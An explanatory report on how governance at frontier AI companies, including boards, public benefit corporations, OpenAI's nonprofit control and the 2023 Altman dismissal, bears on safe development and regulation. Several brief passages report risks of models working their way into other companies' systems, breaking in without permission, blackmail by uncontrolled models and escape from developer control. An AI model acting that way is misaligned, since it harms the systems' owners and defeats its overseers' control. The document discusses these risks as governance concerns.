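# Governance structures inside AI companies and the secure development of AI

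## Company governance and secure AI development

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who makes a company's decisions, in whose interest and with what information, and who can overrule or remove the people who make them. Most companies largely adopt the default rules of the state where they incorporate. Some frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, have more unusual structures. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, a trust with no financial stake in the company elects directors. Both companies are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must consider other interests besides shareholders' financial returns. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), start-ups adopted these structures because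 of concerns about AI safety, and they saw themselves as a new kind of company because of what they were building.

The structures are meant to keep commercial pressure from overriding secure development, which includes both protecting models and systems from theft and attack and keeping the models themselves from causing serious harm or acting outside their set limits. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and an intruder who copies that file can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A model can also act outside its limits, for example by breaking into a computer system without permission. Anthropic has acknowledged that its technology has occasionally worked its way into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. Anthropic included both kinds of risk in its 2026 disclosures to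 investors, before a planned sale of shares to the public. The Wall Street Journal's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists risks ranging from sophisticated cyberattacks to possible blackmail by uncontrolled models.

### Boards and fiduciary duty

Delaware corporate law applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, as it does to most large listed American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages a corporation's business or directs those who do. In practice, a board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the top executives. It does not run the company day to day or take part in most product decisions.

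In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors. In start-ups funded by venture capital, the investors usually insist on board seats and on preferred shares that carry extra rights. Fan and Nguyen describe what such investors can influence once they control the board, including who runs the company, what the budget is and whether to sell the business. A chief executive who wants to hold back a profitable product may therefore answer to investors who would profit from its release.

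Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to use their power for someone else's benefit. In Delaware, they owe it to the corporation and its stockholders. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains the duty's two parts, loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation, without self-dealing. It also means never causing the company to break the law for profit, and making a good-faith effort to see that management complies with regulation. Care means that directors must inform themselves of the material facts and examine them critically before they decide.

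Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turns out badly, if a majority of the board had no conflict of interest and the directors acted carefully and in good faith. Only gross negligence breaches the duty of care, and a company's charter can exempt directors from paying damages even for that, though not for disloyalty. Directors of an AI company therefore have considerable freedom even without a special governance structure.

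### What directors may weigh

In a conventional corporation, however, directors must use that freedom to benefit their own company's stockholders. Laster (2024), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes of this kind, gave the fullest recent statement of the rule in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. A stockholder in Meta, the owner of Facebook, had argued that Meta's directors should not pursue profits that damage the rest of the economy, because most investors hold shares across all of it. Laster dismissed the case, holding that directors must seek the long-term value of their own firm and may consider society at large as far as it bears on that value. It often does, since a company that becomes a pariah will not make durable profits.

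There is some dispute about how strict the rule is. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) accepts that directors need not serve their investors' wider portfolios, but argues that the business judgment rule still lets them consider those investors' wishes. On either reading, a conventional board can delay a dangerous AI model on the ground that a disaster would ruin the company, but it cannot comfortably delay the model purely for the sake of third parties while admitting that stockholders will be worse off.

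A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duty to the organisation's stated purpose, and for a charity, the state attorney general is the main party who can enforce that duty. TIME traced OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 to this structure. Because the directors had no duty to increase anyone's profits, they could take a step that seemed likely to wreck an $80 billion valuation.

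Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. However, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters.

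The difference from a conventional company is clearest when someone offers to buy the business. Since a 1986 case involving the cosmetics company Revlon, directors who sell control of a conventional Delaware corporation have had to seek the best price for its stockholders. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, he said, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty.

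For thirteen years no court had ruled on what a PBC's directors owe in that position, until *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* on July 29, 2026, as Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The case did not involve AI. MPower Financing, a student-loan company short of cash, had accepted a rescue from two lenders that would let them raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued the directors who approved it. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to get the highest price, because that would contradict the three-way balance. He left open whether courts should examine the balancing more closely in a sale of control. In *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, Greco and Guarnera (2026) read the decision as meaning that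 PBC directors have no singular obligation to maximise stockholder value in any setting, not only in sales.

### Who can enforce a public benefit

The charter may name humanity as the beneficiary, but members of the public cannot sue to enforce that purpose. Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by an AI model may have a claim under other laws, but cannot sue the board for balancing competing interests badly. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, acknowledged to TIME in 2024 that he knew of no way to sue on behalf of the public interest, and said the corporate form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Public officials need some other source of authority to intervene, as the attorneys general of California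 and Delaware had with OpenAI because of its nonprofit.

Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) put the top estimate of Anthropic's value at the share sale at $2 trillion. Two per cent of that is $40 billion, so a listing would allow a modest fund to bring a suit that otherwise only a handful of giant investors could bring.

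Stockholders who can bring a case still face a standard that is hard to meet. PBC directors satisfy their duty if a decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook read that last phrase as a test for waste. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) explains waste as a deal in which the company receives essentially nothing in return. Cook also found that stockholders who claim the directors were uninformed must show this for all three interests. The MPower plaintiffs had raised only their financial interest, and they lost. Owning stock in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, which matters when the stock could be extremely valuable.

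This protection makes it hard to sue a board that gives up profit for safety, and Anthropic has warned investors that its directors may not resolve conflicts in the stockholders' favour. A board that chooses profit after reading the safety reports and recording its reasons seems about equally hard to sue. *Drakes Landing* does not settle whether it is, because the plaintiffs there wanted more money, not more public benefit.

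Disclosure rules add little accountability. A public benefit corporation (PBC) must send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted its purpose, but the board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring them and assesses the result. The company need not publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it, and CNA notes that the law does not require an independent audit. The PBC form allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but whether they do depends largely on who they are and who can remove them.

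### Why a model's release is a question for the board

Externalities are effects of an activity that are not reflected in its cost to whoever carries it out. Laster gives the example of a factory choosing between a cheap process that pollutes and a cleaner, costlier one. If it chooses the cheap one, its owners collect all the extra profit, while the surrounding community bears most of the damage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has applied the term to AI, naming models that act autonomously, threats to national security and damage to the economy.

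Releasing a model, like running the factory, brings quick gains to the company. Anthropic's prospectus showed revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, the Los Angeles Times reported. In the same prospectus, the company warned that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society. Israel told TIME that the tension is over timing. Every week on the market with the best model is worth money, and every week of further testing gives more confidence that a launch is safe. Executives can usually make that trade-off themselves, but when the possible harm is very large, the decision depends on whose interests the company serves, which is for the board to decide.

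An invented example makes the conflict exact. A developer has finished a model, and its safety staff want several more weeks of testing. Four quantities matter:

- D, what the delay costs the company: $300 million.
- H, the total harm if the model goes badly wrong: $100 billion.
- p, the fall in the probability of that harm that the delay buys: 1%, say from 3% to 2%.
- s, the share of the harm that the company itself would pay for, through damages, penalties and lost business: 5%.

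A director who counts only the harm to shareholders compares D, the $300 million cost of delay, with p × s × H, which is 0.01 × 0.05 × $100 billion, or $50 million. The delay would cost shareholders six times what it saves them, so the director releases the model. A director who accepts the same figures but counts all the harm compares D with p × H, which is $1 billion, and delays the release. The $300 million is less than two days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, based on the $16.8 billion that thezvi reports for the quarter.

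The two directors disagree whenever D lies between p × s × H and p × H, which means any p between 0.3% and 6% if the other numbers are fixed. Both release below that range and delay above it. A PBC director could release or delay. If that director counts each dollar of harm to outsiders as w dollars, the benefit of delay is p × H × (s + w × (1 − s)), which exceeds D when w is above about 0.26. The statute sets no value for w, so a director who chose 0.2 and one who chose 0.5 would make opposite decisions, and the law would probably protect both.

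In practice, nobody can measure p to within a percentage point, and the estimate usually comes from inside the company, where an optimist only has to argue it down to 0.2% to remove the case for delay. Delay can also hurt outsiders if the model would have benefited them. In the example, a director who weighs everyone's interests should release the model after all if waiting costs the public more than $700 million in lost benefits. The share of the harm that shareholders would bear, s, also shrinks as the catastrophe gets worse, because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

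Governance can affect this decision by changing what the decision-maker counts. A different duty, or directors who answer to someone other than investors, can move the comparison from $50 million towards $1 billion even if every outside incentive stays the same. Regulation changes those incentives or, through a prohibition, removes the option. If liability rules raised s above 30%, even a director who considers only shareholders would delay. A tax on the harmful activity would also change the calculation.

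Laster thought regulation was the much better tool for addressing externalities, partly because companies that disliked a stricter Delaware corporate law could incorporate in another state. He drew on Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who had long urged reformers to seek strong regulation instead of expecting profit-seeking companies to restrain themselves. By 2021 Strine's position had shifted. He argued that companies use their power to weaken the political process that is supposed to regulate them, and he called for much wider use of PBCs.

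Corporate law does at least reinforce the rules legislators pass. In Delaware, a director who knowingly breaks the law for profit breaches the duty of loyalty. Suppose a statute banned the release in the example until testing was complete and set a $100 million fine for violations. The fine and the expected harm would total $150 million, half the cost of waiting, so breaking the ban would still be financially better for shareholders. A director who knowingly broke it for that reason would still breach the duty, although some law and economics scholars have defended treating such a penalty as a price.

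## What industry leaders argued in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Between February and November 2023, leaders of OpenAI, IBM, Microsoft, Anthropic and Inflection AI argued publicly that the way their companies made decisions would help keep AI safe and secure. Most of them also asked for government regulation in the same texts.

### The case for company structures

On February 24, 2023, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that it had tried to structure itself so that its incentives matched a good outcome. It capped the returns its shareholders could earn, which gave it less reason to chase unlimited profit and release something catastrophic. A nonprofit governed the company and could override its for-profit interests, and could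 even cancel what it owed to shareholders if safety required it. OpenAI also thought developers like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems.

Sam Altman described the structure in more detail on May 16, when he appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, listed five provisions:

- The principal entity was the nonprofit, a public charity.
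- The nonprofit fully controlled the subsidiary that ran the business, and the subsidiary's profits had a cap.
- Each director owed a duty to the mission of safe and broadly beneficial AGI, with humanity and not investors as the main beneficiary.
- Most directors were independent, and the independent directors held no shares in OpenAI.
- The cap on profits for investors and employees was legally binding, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit.

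Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, later told senators that Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and did not control the company.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, made a more modest recommendation at the same hearing. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), she said that companies developing or using AI should appoint a lead official for AI ethics and set up an ethics board, as IBM had done. She chaired IBM's ethics board. Microsoft had similar arrangements. In Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), its president, Brad Smith, said on May 25 that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI and that a special programme had reviewed about 600 sensitive uses of the technology since 2019. Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, these internal bodies do not change who elects a company's directors or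 whose interests the directors serve.

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told senators on July 25 that Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, but he based his case on the argument that a company at the frontier is well placed to develop safety techniques and to warn others of risks. In September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which makes further training and release conditional on safeguards. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) said on November 1 that the policy was a formal directive of the company's board, which was ultimately accountable to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

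Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running Inflection AI, said in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) that AI companies had tried to follow the precautionary principle and had "all set up public benefit corporations" to try out different incentives and forms of governance. OpenAI, however, was not a public benefit corporation at the time. Suleyman was more concerned with what he called containment. He told Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023) that people should always be able to slow a technology down or even stop it. His book *The Coming Wave*, published that September, contains ten proposals for containment, including a technical safety programme on the scale of Apollo, audits of what models can do, and using bottlenecks in the hardware supply to buy time.

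### Requests for regulation

Seven of these statements are the leaders' own prepared texts. In six, they asked for binding rules or a public regulator. In the seventh, OpenAI's February post, they asked for public standards and for governments to have information about the largest training runs.

| Date in 2023 | Source | Public rules requested |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | OpenAI | Public standards for when to stop a training run, release a model or withdraw it |
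| May 16 | Altman | Licensing or registration for models above a capability threshold |
| May 16 | Montgomery, in the transcript by Hendrix | Rules for high-risk uses of AI, including impact assessments |
| May 22 | OpenAI, in a post on superintelligence | Eventually, an international authority able to inspect developers and restrict deployment |
| May 25 | Microsoft | Licensing of highly capable models, a new agency, and emergency brakes for AI that runs critical infrastructure |
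| July 25 | Amodei | Mandatory safety tests, and cybersecurity standards for stored models |
| November 1 | Amodei | Government testing and auditing regimes that build on company policies |

The proposals differed most over what to regulate. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI and opposed regulating the technology itself, while OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic wanted rules for the most capable models themselves. Under IBM's approach, a company could train a model of any capability, and the law would apply only when somebody put the model to a risky use. This would do little to address theft of the model or its escape from the developer's control during testing.

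Amodei's demands were the most specific. He wanted new models to pass a battery of tests during training and again before release, with priority for national security risks such as the misuse of biology. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, oversee the tests. He acknowledged that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, but said this "may be a necessary outcome". Altman suggested an agency that could take away a developer's licence, according to a comment reproduced in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*.

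OpenAI wanted its strictest proposals to apply only to systems that did not yet exist, which would have exempted its own products for the time being. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They argued that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. They considered the risks of existing AI systems comparable to those of other internet technologies.

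### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies agreed to have their own staff and outside experts test models for dangerous capabilities, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also agreed to publish reports on what their models could and could not do, reward outsiders who found weaknesses, and help users recognise AI-generated images and sound. Other commitments covered research on societal risks and the use of AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

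The most concrete promise was to protect unreleased model weights from theft. Each company would treat the weights as core intellectual property, give access only to employees whose jobs required it, store and use the weights in a secure environment, and run a programme to detect insider threats, meaning employees or contractors who might steal or leak them. Weights could be unreleased even if the public could use the product built on them. Millions of people could use ChatGPT in 2023, for example, but OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models only with its partner Microsoft, as Altman had told the Senate.

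American officials were concerned about foreign governments as well as dishonest employees. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* recounts warnings from the head of the National Security Agency and the State Department's cyberspace ambassador that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. Amodei said malicious people could obtain dangerous AI by stealing it from a company's servers, building it themselves or adapting an open-source model.

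The security promise was weak because it held each company only to its own existing practice. A company had to detect insider threats as well as it did for its other most valuable trade secrets. Trade secrets are worth protecting up to the value of the business they support, but a stolen model could do far more harm than that. In November, Amodei described a standard based on the attacker. For models that would be of real help in a catastrophic attack, Anthropic's policy required security that criminals and other non-state groups could not defeat, and that a government could defeat only with significant effort.

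The commitments also had a narrow scope. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, then the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the eight promises concerned ownership, boards or who should decide on a release, although the companies promised in general terms to empower their trust and safety teams. The text included no penalty for breaking a promise and no outside check on whether companies kept it.

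The companies intended the voluntary commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. When eight more companies joined on September 12, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action. In July, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had argued in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the promises were a valuable first step but had to lead to binding regulation.

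### Structure corrects incentives

The leaders' statements contain four separate arguments for relying, at least in part, on company governance. OpenAI and Altman made the most ambitious one, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Investors who can earn without limit gain from a risky release, while other people bear most of the possible harm.
2. A company's founding documents can limit what investors earn and give the final say to people who do not share in the profits.
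3. People with no stake in the profits will stop a release when the danger to the public outweighs the benefit.
4. Therefore a company with such documents will develop AI more safely than an ordinary company would.

A cap on returns could lead investors to prefer a more careful launch. Suppose a developer can launch a model now, with a 50% chance of earning its investors $1 trillion and a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves them with nothing. Testing for another year would raise the chance of success to 90% but reduce the payoff to $200 billion, because rivals would take some of the market. Without a cap, launching now is worth $500 billion to investors on average, and waiting is worth $180 billion. If their total returns are capped at $100 billion, launching now is worth $50 billion and waiting is worth $90 billion, so they would prefer to wait.

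The cap has this effect only if the likely profits exceed it. If every figure in the example except the cap were a tenth as large, the immediate launch would be worth $50 billion and the careful one $18 billion, and the cap would change nothing. A high cap therefore does little to reduce ordinary commercial pressure, such as the wish to release a product before a competitor does. The remaining check on that pressure is the nonprofit's power to override.

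The third premise is a problem because directors may have the legal power to refuse investors but be unable to do without their support. Altman himself said that the structure helped OpenAI raise the capital it needed, and that Microsoft supplied supercomputers as well as money. A board that drove Microsoft away could have been left in full control of a company that could no longer train models. Altman's testimony had included a partial reply, which was that Microsoft had no seat on the board, the caps were binding, and OpenAI's agreements reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. These are good answers to the question of who had the legal right to decide, but they do not address OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft. Six months after the testimony, the board dismissed Altman, and he returned within days.

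Competition is a further difficulty, because a company that delays a dangerous model does not stop its rivals from releasing theirs. In February, OpenAI replied that its charter included a clause about assisting other organisations with safety instead of racing them in the late stages of AGI development. The clause would help only if OpenAI's leaders recognised that stage when it came and were willing to give up the lead.

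### Insiders learn of the risks first

Amodei's argument depends less on a company's structure than on its position as a developer. He argued that the general improvement of AI is predictable but the arrival of any specific skill is not, so people discover dangerous abilities by testing new models. The developer has each new model first and can add a safeguard as soon as it finds a problem, whereas legislation takes years. If he is right, then until laws exist, public safety depends heavily on developers who look for dangers and act on what they find. It would then be better for careful companies to be at the frontier than to leave it to others.

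Amodei's main evidence was Anthropic's work on biology. Over six months, the company and outside biosecurity experts studied whether AI models could help with the steps in using biology to cause harm that require specialised expertise and can't be found in textbooks. Models could supply some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected that within two or three years they might supply all of them. Anthropic trained its model to be less likely to answer requests for this information, built systems to detect users who made them, and briefed government officials. Congress could hardly have moved that fast, since, as Senator Dick Durbin said at the May hearing, the Senate had been created to slow things down.

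A company that discovers a danger first also has the strongest financial reason to decide that the danger is tolerable. Any developer can believe that it is more careful than its rivals and conclude that it should lead, and if all of them act on that belief, they will race one another. Amodei argued in July that abandoning the technology in the United States would hand it to adversaries who do not share American values. That is a reason for one country not to stop alone, but it does not show that American companies should race one another. He hoped for a "race to the top", in which each company's safety work would push the others to improve.

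Letting outsiders test the models was a better answer to the worry about self-interest. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had invited the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to make a preliminary evaluation of whether the model could carry out certain actions autonomously. Anthropic had also submitted models to independent evaluators. But the evaluators took part by invitation and had no power to delay a release. Amodei also admitted in his testimony that it was hard to understand fully what bad behaviour a model was capable of without broadly deploying it. A developer may therefore not discover some dangers much earlier than its users do.

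### Company rules as a prototype for law

In November Amodei told the governments at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom that policies like Anthropic's were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He argued that nobody yet knew how to write good safety rules for AI, because the science of testing it was at an early stage. Companies would learn which rules work by applying them to their own models. Governments could then write better laws by making the best elements from several companies' policies compulsory.

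He had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, and one of his co-founders had spent half of theirs. Anthropic had also written the policy's requirements into its product plans, so missing a safety deadline would directly affect its ability to train models and release products on time. A legislator could not easily have worked out in advance how much effort such a policy takes or which teams need to grow.

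The strongest objection is that the leading companies would be designing the prototype for regulation. If legislators copy those companies' practices, the companies can comply at little extra cost, while a new competitor has to build the same testing and security departments before it has comparable revenue. Licensing would be more restrictive, since a company without a licence could not compete. Large companies therefore had a commercial reason to ask for rules they already met.

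OpenAI's capability threshold was one reply to this concern. It would have exempted small developers and open-source projects from licensing, so in theory the rules would have burdened only companies with very powerful models. But a challenger would have reached the threshold just as it began to compete with the leaders. Amodei replied that he did not want Anthropic's policy written literally into law, and that governments should build on the policies of many companies. This would have helped limit any one company's influence, but would not have addressed shortcomings that all the companies shared.

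Later events gave some support to both Amodei and his critics. Anthropic reported that more than 16 companies had committed to follow safety and security plans by the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and it counted its own policy as the first. Parts of such plans then became law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS that extends to June 2026, found that modest state bills mirroring industry practice had passed, while the most demanding bills had failed. So company rules did serve as a prototype for legislation, but legislators added little to what the companies were already doing.

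A prototype's owner can also change it easily. Sarah Myers West, a co-director of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, described Anthropic's policy as a pledge to stop building models if their capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Anthropic has since loosened that pledge, as the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* reports.

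### Internal oversight complements regulation

Montgomery and Smith made the least controversial argument, that a country needs both regulation and internal review because each covers something the other misses. Regulators can set general requirements, but they cannot examine every decision inside a company. Microsoft alone had reviewed almost 150 sensitive uses of AI in the preceding 11 months. Internal reviewers can examine such cases individually, but they work for the company whose products they review. Smith wrote that every organisation using advanced AI would have to develop its own governance, but that society should not leave the guardrails to technology companies alone.

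One objection to internal governance and voluntary commitments is that, in politics, they can substitute for law. An ethics board or a set of promises made at the White House lets legislators feel that somebody is dealing with the problem, and companies get credit for responsible behaviour whether or not a law follows. IBM's proposal for "precision regulation" was especially open to this criticism because it would have left the development of models to internal oversight alone.

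In 2023 the companies could answer that they were asking for regulation, often in detail, and had agreed to let law replace their July commitments. Altman told the senators that companies had their own responsibility whatever Congress did. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had also said that the industry need not wait for Congress. The strength of the companies' answer depended on whether they would still want regulation when legislators were ready to pass it.

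### How positions shifted by 2025 and 2026

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a hearing about competition with China. A senator asked how harmful it would be if the United States adopted a heavy-handed system of prior government approval like Europe's. Altman said it would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). The question's wording invited that answer, and a person can oppose a heavy-handed system while supporting a light one, but two years earlier Altman had proposed requiring a licence to release a model, which is a form of prior approval. Goldman's *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S* (2025) reported that he now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and that he hardly mentioned AI safety.

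Smith had moved in the same direction. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that he, Altman and the other two witnesses urged a hands-off approach, although Microsoft had called for licensing and a new agency in 2023. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed standards from NIST, Smith said yes, but Altman replied, "I don't think we need it," and added that it could be helpful, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

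By June 2026 OpenAI was asking for mandatory rules again, but without a government veto. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, evaluate the most capable models before public release. The centre could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also supported annual independent audits of a developer's safety framework, internal controls and governance structures.

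In exchange, OpenAI wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks. The following month, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the new laws in California, New York and Illinois as progress towards a common baseline in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. The company was praising the state laws as a model for the federal law that would replace them.

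Anthropic's position changed less. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, it published its own framework with an essay by Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), which compared political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the wise but very slow tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. The Trump administration had recently issued an executive order on formally voluntary testing of frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) noted that Amodei went further, calling for mandatory third-party testing and government power to block high-risk releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft and identified the power to block as the sharpest difference from OpenAI's plan.

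The framework is more tentative than that comparison suggests. Anthropic (2026) wrote that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, but offered the details as options and said policymakers could begin with something lighter. In one option, an agency could fine a developer or prohibit further releases if an independent evaluation was missing, was inadequate, or found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk, and it might have to ask a court to impose the penalty. Anthropic also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed rules at least as strong as the framework's most demanding proposals.

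Both companies now wanted security to be a legal duty. OpenAI's proposal would require cybersecurity and insider-threat protections for unreleased model weights, similar to the White House promise of July 2023. Anthropic's would extend the duty to the whole development environment, including the computers that train and run models, and require developers to test their own defences regularly and report the findings to the government.

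Under OpenAI's plan, a developer that received an alarming evaluation could still release the model if it published the findings and explained its response. The company's executives and directors would still make the final decision. At OpenAI, the nonprofit has the power to appoint these people.

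## Nonprofit control at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that the strongest AI systems would need computing power costing billions of dollars, and they set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control to raise the money. The nonprofit's directors used that control in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but agreed within five days to take him back. A restructuring in October 2025 kept the nonprofit in charge of safety and security but gave it less say over the rest of the business.

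### The 2019 design

OpenAI (2019) called its new subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. It negotiated the limit on returns with each investor and employee in advance, and any excess would go to the nonprofit. In the first round the limit was 100 times the investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. It also expected that, if it succeeded, it would create far more value than it owed to investors and staff, and it intended the cap to spread most of that value widely.

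OpenAI capped investors' returns and also limited their influence over decisions. The nonprofit's board chose its own new members, so investors could not elect directors who would favour them. The subsidiary's first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came first, even if that meant losing some or all of their stake. This warning appeared in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork.

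Directors could also be influenced by their own financial interests. To limit this, only a minority of them could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for example on payouts. In March 2019, the board had three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five outsiders, including Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation had invested in the subsidiary.

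These provisions covered investors and directors, but not the possibility that the staff would side with the chief executive against the board. This omission mattered little in 2019, when the subsidiary had about 100 employees and no commercial products. By November 2023 it had about 770 employees, many with a stake in its profits.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and took him off the board. They were Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. The board said publicly, without giving examples, that Altman had not been "consistently candid"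 with the directors and that this had made it harder for them to do their job.

Altman's dismissal took legal effect at once, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a vote. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return, and the board replaced its first interim chief executive with a second. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. By the end of Monday, more than 700 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was now in doubt.

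Late on Tuesday the company announced an agreement in principle to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, became the third member. The outgoing directors won some concessions. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and he accepted an outside investigation. He rejoined the board with three new directors in March 2024, after the investigation ended.

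The old board kept its legal power throughout. No court overruled it, and Altman could return as chief executive only because the directors agreed. But in practice they could not make the dismissal hold. If they had refused to reinstate him, they would have controlled a company with very few people left to run it. Most of the researchers would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, under an ordinary corporate board and without OpenAI's profit cap. From the directors' point of view, that could have been worse than giving in.

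### Amoral drift and the board's mistakes

One explanation for the board's defeat is the "amoral drift" that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described in a 2017 article on shareholder welfare. It can occur in companies whose owners care about more than money. Suppose that a company's shares are worth $100 each while it avoids polluting, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $105. Each of the company's 10,000 shareholders owns one share and would give up $15 to prevent the pollution. But one shareholder's decision will almost certainly not change the outcome, so they all sell to gain $5. By their own reckoning, each ends up $10 worse off.

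Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, applied this idea to OpenAI soon after the dismissal. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, so nobody could buy control from shareholders. But a competitor could hire the staff, who accounted for much of the company's value. An employee who stayed behind alone would have given up pay and shares without saving the mission, so even employees who cared a great deal about the mission had reason to sign.

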